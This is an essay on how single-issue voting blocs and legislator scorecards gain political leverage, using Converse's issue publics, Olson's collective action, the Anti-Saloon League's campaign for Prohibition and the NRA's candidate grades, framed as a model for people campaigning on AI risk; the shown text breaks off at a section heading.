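# Single-issue voting blocs and candidate scorecards as models for AI safety politics

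## How can a committed minority outweigh an indifferent majority?

A single-issue voting bloc is a group of citizens who will abandon a candidate they otherwise prefer over one policy. American lobbies against alcohol, for gun ownership and for environmental protection have spoken for such voters, or claimed to, and have influenced legislators on issues that most voters consider low priorities. These lobbies publish scorecards that rate legislators by their votes on chosen bills, ask candidates to sign pledges, and threaten to defeat those who refuse. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through loss of human control or through misuse, have begun to borrow these methods, though only polling can suggest how many citizens would vote on that fear.

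An ordinary opinion poll measures which side people take, but a legislator who wants to keep her seat also needs to know the salience and intensity of their views. Salience is how much an issue weighs with a person when they choose a candidate. Intensity is how much they will give up for the issue, whether money, time or a vote for their own party. The two usually go together, but a voter may weigh school funding heavily when choosing between two candidates of the same party and still never cross party lines for it. A single-issue voter will vote against an otherwise preferred candidate because of one issue, which requires both high salience and high intensity.

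### How few people follow any one issue

Most people have no settled opinion on most policies. The classic evidence comes from Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), he used long interviews from the 1950s to sort Americans by how they talked about parties and candidates. Only 2.5% relied on an abstract standard such as liberal versus conservative, and another 9% mentioned one but didn't rely on it much. The largest group, 42%, considered what a party would do for farmers, workers or another group. Another 24% credited or blamed a party for good or bad times, or for one narrow policy, and the remaining 22.5% said nothing about policy at all.

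Converse also compared the same people's answers to the same questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from tossing a coin. If 30% of people held a fixed opinion and the other 70% answered at random, half of that 70% would repeat their answer by chance, making a total of 65%, or 13 in 20. Converse tested a model of this kind, with a stable core and a random remainder, and found that it fitted almost perfectly on one question, about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, apparently because a small number of people had really changed their minds.

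To test whether bad questions explained the unsteady answers, Converse looked at people who had brought up a controversy unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the matching question were much steadier, nearly as steady as people's attachment to a party. Everyone was asked the question in the same words, so the wording does not explain why people who did not care about the issue gave less steady answers.

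Converse used the term "issue public" for the people who hold a real opinion on a controversy, a minority of citizens who follow that issue closely and judge politicians by it. None of the eight issue publics in the data included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than 20%. They overlapped only loosely, so one person might care about race policy and a neighbour about foreign aid. Converse argued that a controversy has political effects, such as letters to editors and changed votes, only among members of its issue public.

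Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, examined how important Americans felt their own attitudes to be. Those who attached great personal importance to a policy thought about it often, saw the candidates as further apart on it, and based their preferences among presidential candidates partly on it. Their attitudes also resisted change. Krosnick concluded that the public consists of many small issue publics and that most Americans belong to very few, based on their self-interest, the groups they identify with and the values they cherish.

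That resistance to change makes issue publics awkward for politicians, who can lead much of the rest of public opinion. Zaller's influential book had treated survey answers largely as people repeating what political elites were saying. He later accepted that it understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape, and he counted issue publics among its omissions.

### The arithmetic of switching

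Suppose a legislator leads her rival by 52,000 votes to 48,000. Of these 100,000 voters, 60% favour a proposed rule, 20% oppose it and the rest have no view. The rule would change the votes of 1% of its 60,000 supporters, or 600 people, and 15% of its 20,000 opponents, or 3,000 people. Suppose also that all 3,600 currently back her.

If she supports the rule, 3,000 of its opponents switch to her rival and she loses by 49,000 to 51,000. If she opposes it, 600 of its supporters switch and she wins by 51,400 to 48,600. She can keep her seat only by voting against the rule, even though three-quarters of the voters who have a view on it want it.

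A committed minority can outweigh an indifferent majority if it contains more people who will switch their vote over the issue. If 15% of a 20% minority will switch, that is 3% of the electorate, while 1% of a 60% majority is only 0.6%. To defeat a candidate who leads by 52,000 votes to 48,000, the larger group of switchers must also exceed half her lead, or 2,000 votes, because each switcher takes one vote from her and gives one to her rival. An abstention only takes a vote from her, so if the 3,000 opponents stayed home instead, she would still win by 49,000 to 48,000.

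Modest changes to the numbers reverse the result or remove the danger.

| Case | Result if she supports the rule | Result if she opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Loses, 49,000 to 51,000 | Wins, 51,400 to 48,600 |
| 6% of supporters would switch | Loses, 49,000 to 51,000 | Loses, 48,400 to 51,600 |
| 6% of supporters would switch, and she starts from 53,500 to 46,500 | Wins, 50,500 to 49,500 | Loses, 49,900 to 50,100 |
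| Safe seat, starting from 60,000 to 40,000 | Wins, 57,000 to 43,000 | Wins, 59,400 to 40,600 |
| The 3,000 opponents already vote for her rival | Wins, 52,000 to 48,000 | Wins, 51,400 to 48,600 |

If the issue comes to matter more to the majority, and the share who would switch their vote over it rises from 1% to 6%, the majority has 3,600 switchers to the minority's 3,000. With her original lead, she then loses whatever she does, though by less if she sides with the majority. With a slightly larger lead, she wins only if she sides with the majority. In a safe seat, she can vote as she likes. Voters who already support her rival cannot punish her by leaving, so if the rival also opposes the rule, they cannot threaten her however strongly they feel. If the rival favoured the rule, she might win them over by opposing it, and they would matter again. A bloc that always votes for one party permanently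 lacks this leverage.

The example assumes that the switchers know how she voted and that nothing else affects their vote. It shows that yielding to the minority can be rational. Economists have studied the votes of US senators to see whether politicians actually do this.

American parties choose most of their candidates in primary elections, in which ordinary voters take part, so even a legislator in a safe seat can lose to a primary challenger. Turnout in primaries is low, often around a fifth of eligible citizens in a year without a presidential contest. If 25,000 people voted in our legislator's primary, including all 3,000 committed opponents of the rule, those opponents would make up 12% of the voters rather than 3%. Political action committees (PACs) bring money into these contests. An ordinary PAC collects donations and gives limited sums to candidates. A super PAC, which court rulings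 made possible in 2010, may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Gould (2021) lists the law on elections, redistricting and political money among the forces that shape legislators' incentives, along with the internal rules of legislatures, which get less attention.

### Why some groups organise

Three thousand scattered voters will not worry a legislator who has never heard of them. Someone has to find them, keep them informed and convince her that they exist, which takes money and effort. The economist Mancur Olson explained why some groups manage this when much larger ones do not.

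*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) starts from collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to obtain them. Suppose a tariff would bring five manufacturers $50 million each and cost 30 million households $10 each. The households would lose $300 million in total, and the firms would gain $250 million. But if a $2 million lobbying campaign would secure the tariff, any one of the firms would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. A household can save at most $10 by resisting, and it will save that $10 anyway if others resist successfully. So a sensible household does nothing, even if every household thinks the tariff is a bad idea.

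Olson found that larger groups have three cumulative disadvantages. Each member receives a smaller share of the benefit, any handful of members is less likely to gain enough to cover the cost for everyone, and organising the group takes more bargaining, communication and staff. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from paying the full cost alone, and "latent" if it was so large that nobody would notice whether any one member contributed. On this view, small, active groups can often beat latent ones even in a democracy. *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, repeats an account of a stadium dispute in which a football team assembled a $4 million lobbying campaign for public money while its opponents raised $20,000.

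Some very large groups do have lobbies. Olson's explanation was that unions, farm organisations and medical associations attract members with "selective incentives", which benefit only those who join or penalise only those who refuse. Examples include a service reserved for members or a job that only union members may hold. The lobby is a by-product, funded by people who joined because of these incentives.

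The theory does less well with moral causes, as Olson admitted. If the private feeling of worth that donors get from giving to charity counts as a selfish benefit, then any action counts as self-interested and no evidence could refute the theory. Olson considered treating the Anti-Saloon League, which lobbied against the sale of alcohol, as a by-product of the Protestant churches that supported it, but he thought this missed something central about religious motives.

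Another objection is that large groups may have an advantage in mobilizing. Pamela Oliver, in work on the paradox of group size, pointed out that very large constituencies such as African Americans and women have produced much larger American movements than small ones such as Armenian Americans. A demonstration needs some minimum number of willing people, and a large population is more likely to contain them even if they are a tiny proportion of it. This seems right, and Olson could still be right about the typical member, who may well stay at home, because a movement can rely on its unusual members.

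Voting takes much less time and money than lobbying. Olson argued that sacrifices below a certain threshold hardly affect what people do, which is why millions vote for a party they would never give money to. He quoted Samuel Johnson's view that the eighteenth-century English would have voted to bring back the exiled Stuart kings but would not have paid twenty shillings for it. A latent group whose members would never fund a lobby may therefore still turn out to vote. But voting against one's own party is a bigger sacrifice than turning out, and someone still has to tell the voters which candidate to punish.

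### Votes that can be traced

Most citizens do not know how their representative voted on most of the hundreds of questions before Congress. As Clinton and Tessin (2008) describe, the usual reason for thinking that representatives must behave anyway is that challengers, journalists and interest groups will alert voters if they stray. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold built a theory of Congress around that possibility in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990).

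Arnold divided citizens into attentive publics, who know about an issue and want something done, and inattentive publics, who have no firm preference yet but might acquire one. According to the summary of Arnold on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, a member of Congress estimates what each public wants or would want, how strongly, and how likely the inattentive are to become attentive. She then weights these estimates by the size of each public and gives extra weight to her consistent supporters. People are more likely to become attentive when a policy's effects are large, come quickly and affect their own neighbourhood. They are also more likely to do so when there is an instigator, Arnold's term for an articulate complainer such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

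Before voters can blame a legislator, they must notice an effect, connect it to a government action, and see that she contributed to that action. Arnold called this traceability. Congressional leaders who want to pass something painful try to prevent it, for instance by hiding a pay rise for members in an unrelated bill or by packing many measures into one enormous bill, so that voters can't tie the painful measure to a single vote. A group restores traceability when it picks out one roll call and publishes the names.

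The argument gives unorganised people more power than Olson did. Earlier theorists, chiefly David Truman, had said that politicians treat unorganised groups with care because such groups would organise and retaliate if seriously hurt. Olson replied that this was very hard to test, since one could always say that a quiet group had not been seriously hurt. He also objected that the group's members would still have no individual reason to act. Arnold's version largely avoids the second objection, because an instigator or a rival candidate mobilises the members. A rival who wants the seat has a selfish reason to tell 100,000 people about an unpopular vote.

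Politicians do seem to think this way. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* (Mildenberger and Sahn, 2025) reports two survey experiments that varied, among other things, how easily people could connect a policy or a problem with politicians' actions. Political elites responded to this traceability, but prospective voters were indifferent to it. On that evidence, politicians' fear is real but may be exaggerated.

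Voters who have lived with a policy may behave differently from survey respondents reading about one. Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* compared two employment programmes that the Democrats enacted in the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration, which hired and paid workers directly, increased the Democratic vote, while the Public Works Administration, which subsidised private employment, had no detectable effect. The study concerns credit rather than blame, but it suggests that a visible link to government can considerably affect how people vote once they receive the money.

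More generally, fear of voters may not govern much of what legislators do. Matsusaka (2025) found that on individual roll calls legislators mostly follow their own ideology, whatever their constituents want, and that ideology affects their votes much more than concern about losing re-election. On this account, elections work mainly by selecting people who already tend to agree with their district. The switching example can still hold for a close seat and a vote that people notice. But if Matsusaka is right, a bloc may often gain more by changing who gets elected than by threatening incumbents.

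### Should intensity count?

In the starting case, 20,000 people defeat 60,000, which many supporters of democracy will find objectionable however it happens. Enns and Wlezien call procedural equality, one person and one vote, an important standard in modern democracies. The single-issue voters have not broken that rule, since each of them casts one ballot. But because the other voters were thinking about something else, the minority has obtained a policy that most citizens reject.

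A head count doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose a rule is worth $10 to each of its 60,000 supporters and costs each of its 20,000 opponents $100. The supporters gain $600,000 and the opponents lose $2 million, so adopting the rule by majority vote does more harm than good. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether a nearly indifferent majority should prevail over a passionate minority, and doubted that any constitutional rule could solve the problem. Single-issue voting offers a rough solution without one. Opponents who switch their votes over this issue gain influence by giving up a candidate they prefer on everything else, and because everyone has one vote, a rich opponent has no more of this influence than a poor one.

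That defence is weaker when groups exert influence through money. People can also feel as strongly about defending a privilege or a prejudice as about protecting a vital interest. The defence further assumes that people who care intensely can make their views count, but Olson's theory implies that many groups with a great deal at stake will never organise. Olson ended the book with such groups, naming migrant farm workers as one with urgent common interests and no lobby.

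## How did the Anti-Saloon League bring about Prohibition?

The Anti-Saloon League led the campaign for the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" from January 1920. Enough states had ratified it by January 1919. By Olson's reasoning, the opponents of alcohol should have lost, because they were numerous and scattered, most had little money to gain, and they were up against the country's fifth-largest industry. Time magazine reported in 1927 that 14 ministers, professors and tradesmen had founded the League in 1893 in the library of Oberlin College, Ohio. The League targeted the alcohol trade rather than drinkers, and the historian K. Austin Kerr describes Prohibition as an attempt to reduce drinking by eliminating the businesses that made and sold alcohol.

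### One demand, made of both parties

Two national organisations were already campaigning against alcohol. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had 45 departments, covering causes from prison reform to kindergartens. The Prohibition Party ran its own candidates and won 270,000 votes in 1892, though one of its delegates counted 4 million church members among the country's voters. Some members thought the party's other causes put off respectable churchgoers, and in 1896 they turned it into a single-issue party. Its vote then fell by more than half, according to Aaron and Musto (1981), in *Alcohol and Public Policy*.

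Having only one issue was not enough, because a vote for a third-party candidate with no chance of winning hurts a leading candidate only as much as an abstention would. The Anti-Saloon League ran no candidates of its own, but backed any Republican or Democrat who would vote "dry" (against alcohol) and opposed any who voted "wet". Its founder, the Reverend Howard Hyde Russell, said that it existed "for the purpose of administering political retribution", according to Smithsonian's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, an extract from Daniel Okrent's history of Prohibition, *Last Call* (2010). Wheeler, one of the League's first full-time employees, became its attorney and chief strategist.

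The League supported politicians who voted its way, even if they drank. One legislator told a League official that he drank as much as ever, but that the League had shown him that the saloon's political power was a myth, and he would vote its way in return for its support. Warren Harding, an Ohio senator who became president in 1921, was well known for enjoying whiskey, but EBSCO notes that he had voted for Prohibition.

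Protestant churches gave the League a ready-made membership. Local leagues in individual congregations fed into town, county and state chapters, which offered their votes to candidates as a bloc. The churches also supplied audiences, and their members' regular subscriptions paid for hundreds of full-time organisers. The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller gave money too, but fewer than one American adult in 25 ever contributed. The League's publishing house told supporters whom to reward and punish. The American Issue (1915), the League's newspaper, listed congressmen by name as for or against Prohibition in January 1915, days after the House of Representatives had voted on it.

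Wheeler told the journalist Lincoln Steffens that he worked "the way the bosses do it, with minorities". If a candidate already had 45% of the vote, a League bloc of 6% could give him a majority. In a referendum on alcohol alone, the same bloc would have been a small minority. The method therefore suited elections in which other issues divided everyone else fairly evenly. In Ohio the League opposed 70 sitting legislators from both parties, nearly half the legislature, and all 70 lost. Some of them would presumably have lost anyway, and the League may have chosen opponents it expected to beat, but the defeats still gave the remaining legislators reason to fear opposing the League.

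### The defeat of Governor Herrick

The League's first big test came in 1905. The League wanted a "local option" law for Ohio, which would let the voters of a district close its saloons. Governor Myron Herrick, a Republican, threatened to veto the bill and had it weakened before he signed it. Herrick looked safe for reelection, having won in 1903 by nearly 114,000 votes in a state where Republicans had lost only one race for governor in almost two decades.

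Because Ohio was heavily Republican, the League first looked for someone to beat Herrick for the Republican nomination. When that failed, according to Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence*, it backed the Democratic candidate, John Pattison, who supported temperance. The League held more than 300 rallies against Herrick. On the Thursday before the election, Wheeler obtained a confidential letter in which the Brewers' Association urged its members to help Herrick quietly. He had it photographed and sent thousands of copies to churches in time for Sunday.

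| Year | Herrick (Republican) | Democratic candidate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 475,560 (54.9%) | Tom Johnson, 361,748 (41.8%) | Herrick by 113,812 |
| 1905 | 430,617 (46.0%) | John Pattison, 473,264 (50.5%) | Pattison by 42,647 |

Herrick would have been reelected if about 21,400 of Pattison's voters, or 2.3% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. The churches could plausibly have persuaded that many people. Every other Republican on the statewide ticket won, which is the best evidence that Herrick lost for reasons specific to him.

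Herrick's link to a party boss also set him apart from the rest of the Republican ticket. The Commoner (1905), a Democratic newspaper, reported that George Cox, the Republican boss of Cincinnati, had dominated the convention that renominated Herrick. It listed a revolt against boss rule among the causes of the defeat, along with the Republicans' refusal to endorse regulation of railway rates. The railway issue should have hurt the whole ticket, so it does not easily explain why only Herrick lost. The revolt against Cox might explain it, because voters could blame Herrick in particular for Cox's support. On the same day, Democrats made large gains in Ohio's towns and cities and won the mayor's office in Cincinnati by 15,000 votes. The League clearly worked hard to beat Herrick, but nobody can say how much of the swing it produced.

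Politicians learned the lesson Wheeler intended. Pattison was already ill when he took office in January 1906 and died that June, but the National Governors Association records that Ohio adopted local option for residential districts during his term. Within three years, all but four states had a state league.

### From local bans to the Constitution

The League asked for as much as each place would accept. It began with local option, and by 1913 nearly half the area of the United States was dry, according to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011). The share of the population living in dry areas was smaller because cities resisted. The League then pressed for statewide bans. Three states had one in 1906, nine in 1913 and 23 by 1916.

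State bans did not keep liquor out, because dealers in wet states could ship it to customers in dry ones. Congress tried to stop this in 1913 with the Webb-Kenyon Act, which banned shipping liquor into a state in violation of that state's laws. President Taft vetoed the act, and the House voted 246 to 95 to override him. An override needs two-thirds of each chamber, as does proposing a constitutional amendment, so the League's leaders could see that a national ban might be possible.

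The income tax removed another obstacle to national Prohibition. Liquor taxes had supplied up to 40% of federal revenue, and opponents argued chiefly that the government could not do without them. The League helped Western populists secure the Sixteenth Amendment, which allowed Congress to tax incomes from 1913. At a convention in Columbus that year, the League announced its campaign for a Prohibition amendment (Ohio State University, *Anti-Saloon League*).

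The single demand let the League work with people who agreed on little else. Progressive reformers such as Jane Addams wanted to protect poor families from drunkenness, the Ku Klux Klan hated the immigrants who filled city saloons, and suffragists expected women to vote for Prohibition.

In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a Prohibition amendment, 61 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The League prepared for the 1916 elections with 50,000 lecturers, fundraisers and vote counters, and in one year spent the equivalent of more than $50 million in 2010 dollars. Four more states voted for statewide prohibition. The Methodist Board of Temperance, Prohibition, and Public Morals put the margin at about 75,000 votes in Michigan, the first northern industrial state to adopt a ban, and about 35,000 in Nebraska. Wheeler later said that the League's leaders knew on election night that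 the new Congress would pass the amendment.

Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War. Support barely differed between the parties. *Constitutional Choices*, by Ley and Clayton, reports that House Democrats voted 141 to 64 in favour and House Republicans 137 to 62, which is 69% in each case. Ratification required majorities in the legislatures of 36 of the 48 states and took 394 days. Every state but Connecticut and Rhode Island eventually ratified.

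### How much of this was the League's doing?

Okrent attributes Prohibition largely to Wheeler. Aaron and Musto give the League less credit, arguing that it could "engineer, not manufacture" the result. Their main evidence is that 17 of the 23 states that were dry by 1916 had approved the ban by popular vote. This is strong evidence because a minority that switches its votes between candidates has no special leverage in a referendum. In those 17 states, most people who voted wanted some kind of ban.

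The referendums show broad support for closing saloons, but much less for the national ban that followed. Only 13 states, with a seventh of the country's population, had a "bone-dry" law before the amendment. Other dry states let people import a monthly allowance or make their own wine, and legal consumption of spirits per person rose between 1906 and 1917.

Historians also disagree about how much the war mattered. *Going Dry* concludes that Prohibition would probably have failed without the war. The League argued that brewing wasted grain and coal, and reminded people that the big brewers had German names. Wheeler secretly instigated a Senate investigation of the National German-American Alliance, a civic group that opposed Prohibition, and the hearings revealed that brewers had largely funded the Alliance. *From Temperance to Wheelerism*, a critical article, quotes him telling a colleague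 that $50,000 could not have bought what the League got from the investigation.

Aaron and Musto reply that 16 of the 25 referendum victories between 1914 and 1918 came before the country entered the war, as did the 1914 majority in the House. The war therefore did not create support for Prohibition, but the amendment might still have failed in peacetime, because the House approved it with only about eight votes more than it needed, and wartime feeling could easily have supplied those.

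The rules also favoured the drys. Nearly two-thirds of the congressmen who voted dry in 1914 lived in towns of fewer than 10,000 people. Many state legislatures gave rural counties more seats than their population justified, and each state counted equally towards ratification, whatever its population. A national referendum would have been harder to win. But rural resentment of cities is a less convincing explanation. Aaron and Musto cite research on referendums in rural states which found that support for Prohibition correlated more closely with class than with rural residence. And 17 of the 18 voting members of the Progressive Party, which was largely urban, supported the 1914 resolution.

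Ley and Clayton emphasize the role of the parties more. Prohibition divided both parties' voters, and national elections in this period were unstable, so a bloc willing to switch parties was unusually dangerous to them. Presidents hardly mentioned alcohol in their major addresses between 1872 and 1920. Party leaders could satisfy the League by sending an amendment to the states, without making Prohibition a party cause. The League encouraged this by asking congressmen to support the amendment whatever their own views on alcohol.

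The liquor industry also made the League's work easier, because brewers expected lawmakers to spare beer and left much of the fight against Prohibition to the distillers. On this evidence, the League probably explains why a movement active since the 1820s won a constitutional ban when it did, and why the ban was so strict, though the League did not create the demand for Prohibition.

### Collapse and repeal

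The League helped to write the Volstead Act, the law that enforced the amendment, but Congress gave enforcement little money, providing just over $2 million for 1,500 agents in 1920. The League had persuaded Congress to exempt the agents from civil service rules so that committed prohibitionists could get the jobs, but the posts went to political appointees, many of them incompetent or corrupt. In 1921 the government dismissed 100 agents in New York at one time for misconduct. Washington's best-known bootlegger said that most members of both houses of Congress bought from him. The League's indifference to legislators' private convictions probably weakened enforcement, since a legislator who voted dry out of fear had little reason to spend money on making the law work.

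The law also had many exceptions, including medicinal liquor, communion wine and home-made fruit juice, which could ferment. Prohibition nevertheless partly worked as a health measure. Drinking fell by between a third and a half, according to estimates that Aaron and Musto accept, and the male death rate from cirrhosis of the liver fell from 29.5 per 100,000 in 1911 to 10.7 in 1929.

The League had gone too far politically. The Volstead Act limited beer to 0.5% alcohol, which surprised many people who had thought they were voting only against saloons. City-dwellers, Catholics and recent immigrants felt that the law was aimed at them, and some League leaders confirmed this with insulting remarks about Catholics. In *Pressure Politics*, published in 1928 while Prohibition was still in force, the political scientist Peter Odegard documented the campaign's religious sectarianism and intolerance.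 Wheeler died in 1927, and the League never found another strategist like him.

Even then, its hold on elected politicians seemed secure. After the 1928 elections, 80 of the 96 senators and 43 of the 48 governors supported the amendment. Okrent, interviewed for Smithsonian's *Model Moralist*, said that two years before repeal, many intelligent people still thought Prohibition was permanent.

By then the wets had a single-issue lobby too. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment drew on rich donors, notably the industrialist Pierre du Pont, who told other millionaires that legal alcohol would cut their taxes. About 800 journalists and cartoonists helped with its publicity. An ally, the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, undermined the League's assumption that women would vote dry. By 1930 the association's referendum campaigns had won votes against Prohibition in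 nine states. Ley and Clayton argue that its rise showed politicians that the drys were no longer the only source of single-issue pressure.

In 1913, the income tax had removed the argument that the government needed liquor taxes. The Great Depression brought that argument back, because incomes collapsed and income tax receipts fell with them. The association claimed that liquor taxes would have raised almost $11 billion between 1920 and 1931. Franklin Roosevelt campaigned on repeal in 1932, won, and asked Congress to legalise beer nine days after taking office.

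Repeal needed another amendment, the Twenty-first, and 13 states could have blocked it. Its supporters avoided the state legislatures, where the issue still split both parties and southern drys could have obstructed it. Congress instead sent the amendment to special state conventions, and voters elected the delegates. Each election was in effect a referendum on repeal, so the League had no close contest between a Republican and a Democrat to tip. Repeal won by about 15 million votes to 4 million. Michigan, which had voted dry by 207,000 votes in 1919, now voted for repeal by 547,000. Utah became the 36th state to ratify on 5 December 1933, less than 15 years after Nebraska completed the ratification of Prohibition.

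## How did the National Rifle Association's grades gain force?

In June 1934, less than seven months after Prohibition ended, Congress put a $200 tax on transfers of machine guns and sawn-off shotguns, which gangsters had made notorious. Early versions of this law, the National Firearms Act, would also have required a permit to buy a pistol, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) campaigned hard against them. The NRA was still mostly a sporting body. Union army veterans had founded it in New York in 1871 to improve marksmanship, and it had no lobbying arm or PAC until the mid-1970s.

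### From target shooting to elections

After the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, Congress passed the Gun Control Act of 1968, which banned mail-order gun sales and most sales across state lines. The NRA's leaders disliked parts of the law but thought sportsmen could live with it, which angered many members. In 1975 the NRA set up a lobbying arm, the Institute for Legislative Action (NRA-ILA), and in 1976 a PAC, the Political Victory Fund (NRA-PVF).

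Maxwell Rich, who ran the NRA as executive vice-president, wanted it to do less politics. He planned to sell the Washington headquarters, move to Colorado Springs and concentrate on shooting sports. At the 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati, members led by Harlon Carter and Neal Knox removed Rich and rewrote the bylaws. The NRA fits Olson's account of how large groups come to have lobbies, because it offered members a magazine, training and competitions. But the revolt suggests many of them also wanted the politics for its own sake.

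The new leaders' biggest success in Congress was the Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986. It reopened interstate sales of rifles and shotguns, limited federal inspections of gun dealers and forbade a federal gun register, though it also banned sales of new machine guns to civilians. Democrats controlled the House, and its Judiciary Committee held up the bill until a majority of House members signed a petition to force a vote. The bill's House sponsor, Harold Volkmer of Missouri, was also a Democrat.

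### How the NRA makes a grade

The Political Victory Fund grades candidates of all parties, and only on guns. NRA-ILA's *NRA-PVF Endorsement Policy* (2010) explained that taking sides on other issues would divide the NRA's four million members and the 80 million gun owners it hoped to speak for.

NRA staff grade sitting legislators mainly on their voting records. If a candidate has no voting record, staff read the candidate's questionnaire answers, campaign literature and public statements, interview the candidate, and ask local members what they know. NRA-PVF's *What the Grades Mean* (2015) sets out the grading scale.

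| Grade | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| A+ | A legislator with an excellent voting record who has also worked hard to promote gun rights |
| A | A solidly pro-gun candidate with a record of supporting the NRA's positions |
| AQ | A pro-gun candidate with no voting record, graded on the questionnaire alone |
| B | A generally pro-gun candidate who may have supported some restriction in the past |
| C | A candidate with a mixed record or mixed positions |
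| D | A candidate who usually supports gun control, whatever they say in public |
| F | A consistent opponent, or a leader of efforts to restrict guns |
| ? | A candidate who refused to answer the questionnaire |

The questionnaire makes it hard for candidates to be vague. Hanks published the NRA's 2026 form for US House candidates, with his answers, in *Ron Hanks 2A Record*. On 22 of its 24 questions, the candidate reads a paragraph arguing the NRA's case and must then tick either "I agree with the NRA" or "I disagree with the NRA". Many of the options also commit the candidate to a vote, such as one against background checks on private sales. If a candidate signs the form and later votes the other way, the NRA has written proof of the broken promise.

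The NRA can also penalize candidates who refuse to answer its questions. In early 2018 it asked candidates for the Wisconsin Supreme Court to state their positions on guns, warning in a letter authenticated by Snopes that those who did not respond might receive a "?", which members could read as "indifference, if not outright hostility". This threat works only on candidates who need gun owners' votes and have no other way to win their trust. Glenn Youngkin, the Republican candidate for governor of Virginia in 2021, declined to fill in the form, as Political Wire (2021) reported, while reminding audiences that he was a lifetime NRA member. The NRA did not endorse him, but he won.

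The NRA usually holds back its grades until close to the election, partly because legislators may still cast votes that affect them. In 2010 it published the grades on a website and in the November issue of its members' magazine, which arrived by mid-October, according to NRA-ILA's *The How & Why Behind NRA-PVF's Endorsement Policies* (2010). Gun owners could look up the grades for their own races a few weeks before voting, which made legislators' votes on guns traceable in Arnold's sense.

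Errors in publishing the grades can hurt a loyal candidate. Hanks, a Colorado Republican, complained that his grades in the magazine and on the website did not match. He also said that opponents had persuaded some voters in 2024 that he was a "gun-grabber".

### Friends before party

An endorsement is separate from a grade, and the NRA also considers whether the candidate can win. If a pro-gun incumbent faces an equally pro-gun challenger, the NRA supports the incumbent, regardless of party. NRA-ILA said it would lose all credibility if it abandoned politicians who had stood by it.

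The value of this rule is clearest for a Democrat in a rural district whose Republican opponent also has an A. Her years of awkward votes against her own party earn her an endorsement that her opponent cannot get, and they help her keep gun owners who would otherwise prefer a Republican. Without the rule, the NRA might back the Republican, and the Democrat would gain little from those votes.

The rule annoyed some members, because a pro-gun Democrat also helps to elect Democratic leaders who may favour gun control. In 2010 many of them wrote to ask about Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, who was fighting for his seat in Nevada. The NRA eventually declined to endorse him.

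The rule also makes the NRA's record look better than it is. After the 2004 elections, NRA-ILA's *Congratulations On A Job Well Done!* (2004) announced that 95% of its endorsed congressional candidates had won, including 241 of 251 in the House. But in most years, more than 90% of House incumbents who seek re-election win, so a group that mostly endorses incumbents will nearly always have a high success rate.

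### Did the NRA decide the 1994 and 2000 elections?

Congress required background checks on handgun buyers in 1993, and in 1994 it banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. That November, the Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. President Clinton told a reporter that 20 members had lost their seats because of the fight over the weapons ban, and that the NRA was the reason Republicans controlled the House.

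Two of the defeats became famous. Tom Foley, the Democratic speaker, narrowly lost his seat in Washington state, but he had also angered voters by suing to overturn the term limits they had approved. Mike Synar of Oklahoma lost the Democratic primary. The NRA had endorsed him in 1980 (WGBH, 2017) but later turned against him. Tobacco companies and ranchers also wanted him defeated.

In *The Impact of Political Interests in the 1994 and 1996 Congressional Elections*, Kenny, McBurnett and Bordua (2004) tested whether NRA endorsements changed candidates' vote shares. They found that an endorsement in 1994 clearly helped Republican challengers, somewhat helped Republican incumbents and did much less for Democrats. In 1996 the effects were much smaller for everyone. They concluded that the NRA could amplify a swing to one party but could not protect its allies in the other party from it.

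In *The Myth Of NRA Dominance Part III*, Waldman estimated that an NRA endorsement gained Republican challengers about two percentage points, which would change the margin by four. In 1994, 12 Republican challengers won by four points or less, and the NRA had endorsed nine of them. Even if its endorsement decided all nine races, Republicans would have gained 45 seats without it, and they needed only 41 for a House majority.

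Waldman, a liberal writer who wanted Democrats to stop fearing the NRA, also cited research finding that voting for the crime bill containing the weapons ban had hurt incumbents little, if at all. Democrats lost mainly where they had supported Clinton's programme in districts that had voted against him, and Clinton's pollster thought the failed health reform did more damage.

These figures measure the effect of the NRA's endorsement, not how gun owners voted. Exit polls in that year's elections for governor showed that gun owners voted as a distinct group, especially in close races and in states with strict gun laws. An NRA endorsement made little difference to this. Gun owners apparently knew which candidate they wanted without the NRA's help, so a politician could be right to fear them even if the endorsement had little effect.

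The claim that the NRA decided the 2000 election is harder to assess. Wayne LaPierre, who then ran the NRA, told members in 2002 that they were the reason Al Gore was not in the White House. Gore had lost his home state, Tennessee, by 3.9 points, and winning it would have made him president. Waldman replied that Tennessee had been moving towards the Republicans for years. He also cited a survey of more than 1,000 Tennesseans in which 60% wanted the government to do more to restrict the kinds of guns people could buy and 21% wanted it to do less or nothing.

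The trend is good evidence, but the survey is weak evidence because it did not measure how strongly respondents felt. If about 2% of Tennessee's voters switched from Gore to Bush over guns, that would have been enough to defeat Gore, and those voters could easily have come from that 21%. But Gore may have gained suburban votes over guns in states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan. Waldman cites one study that found the issue helped Gore slightly overall.

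Many Democrats believed the NRA's version anyway and avoided the subject for years afterwards. The NRA itself was in poor shape after 1994. The Nation's *The NRA Wants You* described large deficits, an exodus of members and infighting that nearly brought the organisation down in the mid-1990s, though it recovered to almost four million members by 2000. Politicians' fear of the NRA therefore did not depend much on how well it was doing.

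### The Democrats disappear

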